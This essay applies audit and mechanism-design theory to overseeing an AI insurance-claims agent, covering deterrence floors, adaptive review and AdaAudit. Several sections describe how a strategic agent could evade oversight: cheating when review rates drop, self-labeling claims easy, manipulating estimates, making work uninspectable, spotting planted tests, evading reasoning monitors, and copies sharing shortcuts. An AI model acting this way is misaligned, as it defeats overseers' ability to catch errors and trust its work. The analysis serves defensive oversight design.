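$$\frac{3}{n} \times h_i < 200, \quad \text{that is, when } n > \frac{3h_i}{200}.$$

A windscreen claim needs more than six clean reviews, a $4,000 claim more than 60, and a surgery request more than 150,000. An office that gets 1,000 surgery requests a year would need more than 150 years to collect that evidence, so the stakes should determine the level of oversight even when a request looks easy. The calculation also assumes that future cases resemble past ones and that the agent isn't waiting for a valuable opportunity to misbehave.

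Some overseers will refuse to put a price on a death. They can limit the total chance of one instead. If an office receives 1,000 surgery requests a year, each with a 0.01% chance of a fatal error, the chance of at least one death without review is about 10%. If reviewers catch every error, the office must review at least 900 requests to lower that chance to 1%. If they miss a tenth of errors, it must review all 1,000.

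Meta's RADAR already makes such an exception for sensitive code. The exception costs little when few decisions are irreversible. Reviewing all 1,000 surgery requests costs $200,000, and the office can still use an adaptive rule for the ordinary claims. But the office has to recognize the irreversible decisions in advance, and the decision on a routine-looking request to renew a prescription could be one of them.

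## Agents that respond to the audit rule

A strategic agent makes more wrong decisions when it benefits from them, so its error rate depends partly on how much the office reviews. The office then has to work out how much review makes honesty the agent's better choice, and that amount depends little on how hard the claims are.

### The deterrence floor

Suppose the agent gains $g$ from a violation that nobody detects and loses $P$ if a reviewer detects it. The office reviews a random share $q$ of claims, and a review exposes a violation with probability $d$. The agent's expected payoff from a violation is

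$$(1 - qd)\,g - qd\,P.$$

Honesty pays at least as well when this is zero or less, which requires

$$q \ge \frac{g}{d\,(g + P)}.$$

If the penalty is nine times the gain and reviewers never miss, the office has to review 10% of claims, or 10,000 a year, at a cost of $2 million. Learning takes far fewer reviews. The selective sampler uses about 640 when all the rulebooks agree, and the office can certify an agent with a 0.5% error rate after about 370.

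| Penalty | Reviewers catch every violation | Reviewers catch half | Reviewers catch 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 times the gain | 1% | 2% | 7% |
| 9 times the gain | 10% | 20% | 74% |
| Equal to the gain | 50% | 100% | impossible |
| None | 100% | impossible | impossible |

The last column uses the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. "Impossible" in the table means that an agent still gains from violations even when the office reviews every claim.

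The formula doesn't include the agent's honest error rate, so the office would still have to review 10% of claims even if they became so simple that an honest agent never got one wrong. When deterrence works, the 10,000 reviews turn up only honest mistakes and look unnecessary, so an adaptive rule lowers the review rate. Once the rate falls below 10%, the agent gains from violations again.

So the office has to commit to reviews that don't seem worthwhile individually. If it can't, and decides each day whether to review, it would stop reviewing an agent that never cheated, and the agent would then start cheating. The two settle where neither gains by changing. The agent cheats on 5% of claims, the rate at which reviewing breaks even for the office, and the office reviews 10% of claims, the rate at which cheating breaks even for the agent. The office's total cost is then $20 million a year,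 as much as reviewing everything, compared with $2 million if it commits to the same 10% rate.

### Rates for reports of different value

In the claims office, some false reports pay more than others. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* works out the review rates for that case. In its model, many agents each report a category and receive the payment attached to it. The overseer announces the rates, and the agents then settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the overseer.

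Suppose garages report damage as minor, moderate or severe, and the insurer pays $1,000, $2,000 or $3,000. A garage caught making a false report loses the payment plus $1,500. A garage with a minor repair gains $1,000 by calling it moderate and risks $3,500, so the insurer has to review just over $1{,}000/3{,}500$, or 29%, of moderate reports. Calling the same repair severe gains the garage $2,000 and risks $4,500, so the insurer has to review just over $2{,}000/4{,}500$, or 44%, of severe reports. No garage gains by falsely reporting minor damage, so the insurer never reviews those reports.

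A rate slightly below the threshold can be much worse than one slightly above it. In an example with two categories, the threshold is 25%. Just above it, everyone is truthful and the overseer's payoff is almost 1.875. At exactly 25%, the worst equilibrium has every low-value agent lying, and the payoff is 0.25. (For this reason no exactly optimal rule exists in the example, because the overseer can always go a little closer to 25%.)

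These thresholds depend on payments and penalties, not on how many garages have something to lie about. That number does affect whether deterrence is worth the cost. If 9,900 of 10,000 reports are truly severe and 100 cars have minor damage, keeping the 100 honest takes about 4,400 reviews, or $880,000, while letting them all lie costs $200,000. Giving up on deterrence can therefore be justified when few garages have something to lie about, but a review rate partway to the threshold achieves little.

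An overseer who doesn't know the mix can learn which rates work best. Only about $2m^2$ candidate rates matter for $m$ categories, and a bandit algorithm that tries them has regret of order $n\sqrt{Tm^2\log m}$ over $T$ rounds with $n$ agents. But a fixed budget can make the problem impossible to solve. If the office can review at most about 2,200 of the 10,000 reports, it is an equilibrium for every garage to report severe damage, whatever rule the office chooses.

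The theorem most relevant to adaptive oversight shows that audit rules that respond to the reports do no better than fixed rates, if the overseer knows the true mix and penalties rise no faster than payments in proportional terms. A garage cares only about the rate it ends up facing, and the office could have announced that rate at the start. The proof assumes so many agents that none of them can shift the totals. One AI agent that decides all 100,000 claims can shift them, so the proof doesn't cover the main example. The theorem also covers only one round of reports, so it leaves out rewarding good behaviour later.

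### Lighter inspection as a reward

Over many rounds, an overseer can make future inspection depend on what reviewers find now. Greenberg (1984), in *Avoiding tax avoidance*, proposed such a scheme for taxpayers. Everyone belongs to one of three groups:

- In the *warning group*, audits are fairly common. A taxpayer whom auditors catch cheating moves to the last-chance group.
- In the *last-chance group*, audits are rare. An honest taxpayer returns to the warning group after an audit, and a cheat goes to the permanent group.
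- In the *permanent group*, auditors check every return for ever.

Suppose auditors check 50% of the warning group and 1% of the last-chance group. A patient taxpayer cheats in the warning group, soon gets caught, and then stays honest for a long time to avoid the permanent group. About 2% of taxpayers are in the warning group at any time, so both the cheating rate and the overall audit rate are about 2%. Without any fine, a fixed rule would have to audit everyone.

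The saving depends on taxpayers being extremely patient. If a caught cheat loses only the gain from that lie, taxpayers in the last-chance group stay honest only if they care about gains some 10,000 rounds ahead. That requirement is absurd for people who file once a year, though fines would shorten the horizon. But an AI agent that decides 100,000 claims a year gets through 10,000 in about five weeks.

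Honest mistakes cause more trouble. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) point out in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* that if auditors sometimes classify honest people as cheats, everybody ends up in the permanent group. With the rates above, an honest claims agent with a 0.5% error rate would reach that group after about 100,000 claims. Until then, it would spend about 80% of its time in the warning group, and the office would review 40% of its claims, more than it would review for a calculating cheat.

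In Winston Harrington's 1988 model of pollution inspections, firms belong to one of two groups, neither of which is permanent. Firms in the good group face rare inspections and small fines, but a violation moves them to the bad group, where inspections are frequent and fines are large. A firm that passes an inspection in the bad group returns to the good group with some probability.

Cason and Gangadharan tested the model on 114 students, who each chose 61 times whether to comply. In the bad group, inspectors came half the time and the fine was 300, for an expected fine of 150. Complying could cost 200, but it was still worthwhile if passing an inspection gave a student a 90% chance of returning to lighter treatment. That chance was worth about 112, which raised the total benefit of complying to 262. Economists call this extra incentive *leverage*. With a 10% chance of return, it was worth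 only about 26, and violating paid better.

| Cost of complying | Violations with a 10% chance of return: predicted, observed | Violations with a 90% chance of return: predicted, observed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0%, 22% | 0%, 18% |
| 200 | 100%, 49% | 0%, 37% |
| 375 | 100%, 81% | 100%, 64% |

Leverage worked in the predicted direction but much more weakly than predicted. At a cost of 200, the better chance of return should have eliminated violations in the bad group, but it only reduced them from 49% to 37%. Cason and Gangadharan explain the results with a model in which people usually make the better choice when it is much better but often miss it when the difference is small. An office that set its review rate exactly at the deterrence floor would get many violations from agents like these.

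A less obvious problem is that students in the good group violated the rules 73% to 93% of the time when violating was the better choice. In this model, a firm values lighter inspection because it can then cheat. With a cost of 200 and a 90% chance of return, a firm that plays perfectly spends 69% of its time in the good group, cheating. Medicare's home health agencies have a better reason to want spot checks, since even an honest agency saves paperwork.

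*The Good, the Bad, and the Regulator* (Clark, Friesen and Muller, 2004) compared Harrington's scheme with one by Friesen that never inspects the good group and moves firms from it to the bad group at random. It found a trade-off between compliance and the number of inspections, and Friesen's scheme needed slightly fewer inspections.

Figures from real regulators are consistent with leverage but don't prove it, and nobody has comparable figures for an AI agent. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, gives Harrington's figures for Connecticut, which found about 800 pollution violations in an average year and imposed penalties in 21 cases, averaging $221. Firms there and elsewhere still complied most of the time. Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory dealing*, offer another explanation: an agency may tolerate violations in some areas in exchange for compliance in others.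 Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, shows that Harrington's result depends heavily on the assumptions that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs.

A claims office keeps its old files, so it can respond to an error by auditing earlier claims, which pollution inspectors cannot do. Cason and Gangadharan describe a 1993 experiment by James Alm and colleagues in which a detected lie led to audits of either later or earlier tax returns. Auditing later returns produced less compliance, since a cheat could behave until the audits ended. Suppose the office reviews 1% of claims and reopens the previous 1,000 after each error. An agent that cheated on every tenth claim would make about 100 violations before the first discovery, and the office could find nearly all of them. Reopening old claims does little against an agent that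 cheats once in 10,000 claims. For an honest agent with a 0.5% error rate, it would add about 5,000 reviews a year, or $1 million.

### Audits that follow the agent's stake

An agent can be reviewed less often when it has more to lose in the future from being caught. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) turns this into a rule with proven limits on both audits and lost value. In its model, $K$ agents compete for one resource in each of $T$ rounds. Each agent reports how much the resource is worth to it, between 0 and 1. The planner gives the resource to the agent with the highest report and can then pay for an audit that reveals that agent's true value. The planner can't fine anyone or take the resource back, but can ignore a liar's reports from then on.

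Suppose two AI agents compete 100,000 times for an hour of a senior adjuster's time. An agent that lies gains at most 1, the value of that hour. With probability $p$, it is audited and loses its future hours, which are worth $V$. Its expected loss from lying is $pV$, so it does at least as well by being honest when $p \ge 1/V$.

With a fixed audit rate, Dai and colleagues prove that the total loss of value is at most $K(K-1)/p$. Auditing 1% of hours takes 1,000 audits and limits the loss to 200. Their adaptive mechanism, AdaAudit, instead audits the winner with probability

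$$\min\left(\frac{4(1 + K^2)}{(T - t)\,\hat q\,c},\; 1\right),$$

where $T - t$ is the number of rounds left, $\hat q$ is the estimated share of rounds that the agent wins, and $c$ is a minimum value that at least one agent's report always deserves. If each agent wins half the hours and $c$ is 0.5, this is 80 divided by the number of rounds left:

| Hours left | Audit rate |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.08% |
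| 10,000 | 0.8% |
| 800 | 10% |
| 80 or fewer | 100% |

That comes to about 650 audits, plus those needed to estimate $\hat q$. The loss is at most $K^2$, or 4, however long the agents compete. Auditing at a fixed rate would take 50,000 audits to keep the loss within the same limit.

The audit rate rises towards the end even if the agent's record is clean, which is the reverse of how factory inspection rules work. Near the end an agent has too little left to lose, and some will lie even though an audit is certain. But each can lie only once before the planner excludes it, so the total damage stays small.

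In general, the number of audits is of order $K^3 \log T / c$, which grows slowly with the number of rounds $T$ but quickly with the number of agents $K$. With ten equal agents, the formula gives about 28,000 audits in 100,000 rounds. Dai and colleagues also prove that some loss of order $K$ is unavoidable, and that a planner whose expected number of audits is below some constant can lose value of order $\sqrt{T/\log T}$. Both limits hold even if the planner knows how the agents' values are distributed, because they come from the lack of any immediate punishment.

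Agents can manipulate the estimate $\hat q$ itself. Suppose the estimate would go badly wrong one time in 100,000 if everyone were honest. An agent can watch the data come in, behave normally while the estimate looks sound, and interfere only when chance has already pushed the estimate towards failure. In Dai and colleagues' illustration, this raises the chance of failure from $1/T$ to as much as $1/\sqrt{T}$, which is about one in 316 when $T = 100{,}000$.

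Their remedy is to ask all the agents whether each new estimate is wrong. If an estimate is too high, the agent it describes faces too few audits, and its rivals have a reason to object. If it is too low, that agent faces too many audits and objects itself. Any objection restarts the estimation, during which the planner audits every win by the agent being estimated.

The theorem shows that an equilibrium with these properties exists, but agents might settle on a different one. The remedy also requires that agents know roughly how often their rivals should win and that they don't collude, which are strong assumptions for copies of one model. It can tolerate somewhat inaccurate audits. If every agent can skew an audit's result by the same limited amount, all of them exaggerate by that amount and the ranking stays the same. But the theoretical model assumes that honest agents know their own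 values exactly. A claims agent with a 0.5% error rate would lose its place after 200 reviews on average.

### What an AI agent could lose

An AI agent has no wages to forfeit, so it isn't obvious what $P$ stands for. Its meaning is clearest in training. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for cutting a corner undetected and $-9$ when a reviewer notices. If reviewers check 10% of cases and never miss a violation, the average reward for cutting corners is zero. If they check only 5%, the average is 0.5, and training strengthens the habit. The deterrence floor applies here even if the agent has no foresight, because training responds to the average reward. But if reviewers never recognise some kind of violation, $d$ is zero for that kind and no review rate will discourage it.

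After training, the office can threaten to replace the agent or restrict what it may do. This works only if the threat changes the agent's behaviour. AdaAudit would have to audit a model every time if it were indifferent to further use. If the model cared a great deal, it would be easier to deter from small violations but would also have more reason to hide large ones.

The office can also penalise the company that supplies the agent. If the supplier saves $5 a claim by using a weaker model and owes $500 for each bad decision that a reviewer finds, a review rate of 1% is enough to offset the saving. Five honest errors found in a year would cost it only $2,500. Heyes describes how such penalties fail with polluters. Some firms put their riskiest operations into subsidiaries with few assets, and some spend money on contesting penalties that they could have spent on complying. A supplier may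 also be unable to control its model's behaviour precisely enough for penalties to work.

In Heyes's model, high fines for breaking a rule discourage firms from reporting their own violations, so more violations go uncorrected. For the claims office, this suggests penalising an error less if the agent reports it. Rewards for honesty might also help, although Henderson, in *Auditing with Rewards for Honesty and Punishments for Cheating*, found in an online experiment that small rewards were ineffective or backfired. A small chance of a large reward did reduce cheating when combined with punishment.

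### Signals the agent does not produce

Much of the saving from adaptive review comes from reviewing easy cases less. If the agent decides which cases look easy, it can choose its own review rate, and only the lowest rate it can reach deters cheating. Suppose the agent labels 90,000 claims easy and 10,000 hard, and the office reviews 1% of the easy ones and 91% of the hard ones, for a total of 10,000 reviews, the same number that a 10% floor requires. An agent that wants to cheat will label the claim easy and face a 1% rate, so the penalty would have to be 99 times the gain to deter it.

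The agent's confidence score, its case summaries and its choice of which claims to pass to a human all have this weakness. The amount claimed, the type of policy and the customer's history come from other people, so the office can safely vary its review rate by these as long as the lowest rate is high enough. It can also fairly safely use disagreement among rulebooks that the insurer wrote, but not disagreement among copies of the agent, which may all cheat in the same way. AdaAudit similarly estimates stakes from who wins rather than from the values that agents report.

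Complaints are another outside signal, but overpaid customers rarely make them, so an agent that learned to avoid complaints would learn to overpay.

An agent can also make its work harder to check. Heyes describes polluters that invest in "uninspectability", for example by adding harmless sections to a plant so that inspectors are less likely to sample the dirty one. In his model, more frequent inspections encourage this and more thorough ones discourage it, so regulators should favour fewer, deeper inspections than the usual theory suggests. Suppose a $200 review catches 40% of violations and a $400 review catches all of them. To reach the 10% floor, the office could run 25,000 of the cheaper reviews for $5 million or 10,000 of the thorough ones for $4 million.

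### Evidence from current models

One way to catch a strategic agent is to monitor its written reasoning. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher quoted in the AI news publication Transformer, says this monitoring has "no good substitute now". OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could evade such monitors in adversarial tests. OpenAI thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, but these could include the simple claims that an adaptive rule reviews least.

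An office that can't rely on the agent's written reasoning can still compare its results. If an agent quietly did worse work on one kind of claim, an overseer who saw only those claims might conclude that they were difficult. The office could hold difficulty constant by submitting pairs of claims that differ only in a detail that shouldn't matter. An ordinary test would need about 490 independent claims on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between error rates of 10% and 16%.

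The agent might also recognise planted claims as a test. Transformer reports that Astra's written reasoning showed much more awareness of being tested than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also writes down less of its reasoning, so it may notice tests more often than its written reasoning shows. The outside evaluator Apollo Research thought its own tests of Astra were of limited use for this reason. A model that suspects a test may still behave the same way, and if it is equally suspicious during real work, suspicion alone can't help it distinguish tests from real work. The problem is worse for planted claims than for random review of finished claims, because when the office draws its sample after the agent has decided, there is no test for the agent to notice.

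If an office runs many agents that can see one another's work, one agent's shortcut might pass without review and the others might copy it. Their errors would then no longer be independent, and a hundred agents could provide little more evidence than one. Hiding unreviewed work from other agents would reduce that risk.

### If most errors are honest

Most of a claims agent's mistakes today probably come from ambiguous policies and misread documents, and no penalty will fix those. OpenAI's results give this view some support. Astra evaded monitors largely in tests where it was instructed to, and overall it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

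If the office accepts this view, it can set its review rate by what it needs to learn and rely on catching a strategic agent instead of deterring one. Raising the random check from 1% to the 10% floor takes 9,000 more reviews, which cost $1.8 million. With an honest error rate of 0.5%, those reviews would catch about 45 mistakes worth $180,000, so the net cost of deterrence is about $1.6 million a year. Under the 1% check, a strategic agent costs about $400,000 before a reviewer finds a violation. This is much cheaper than deterrence, provided the office recognises that the violation was strategic and replaces the agent with one that behaves differently, which another copy of the same model may not do.

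Applying the floor to all 100,000 claims is worth the cost only if a violation costs more than about $16,000, or $160,000 if there is a 10% chance that the agent is strategic. But the office can apply it to only a few expensive claims. Suppose 2,000 of the claims are settlements worth $50,000 each, and the penalty rises with the amount. Raising the review rate on these from 1% to 10% costs $36,000 a year. With a 1% review rate, a strategic agent could get about 100 of them wrong before a review found one, a loss of $5 million. Even a 1% chance that the agent is strategic would therefore justify the extra reviews.
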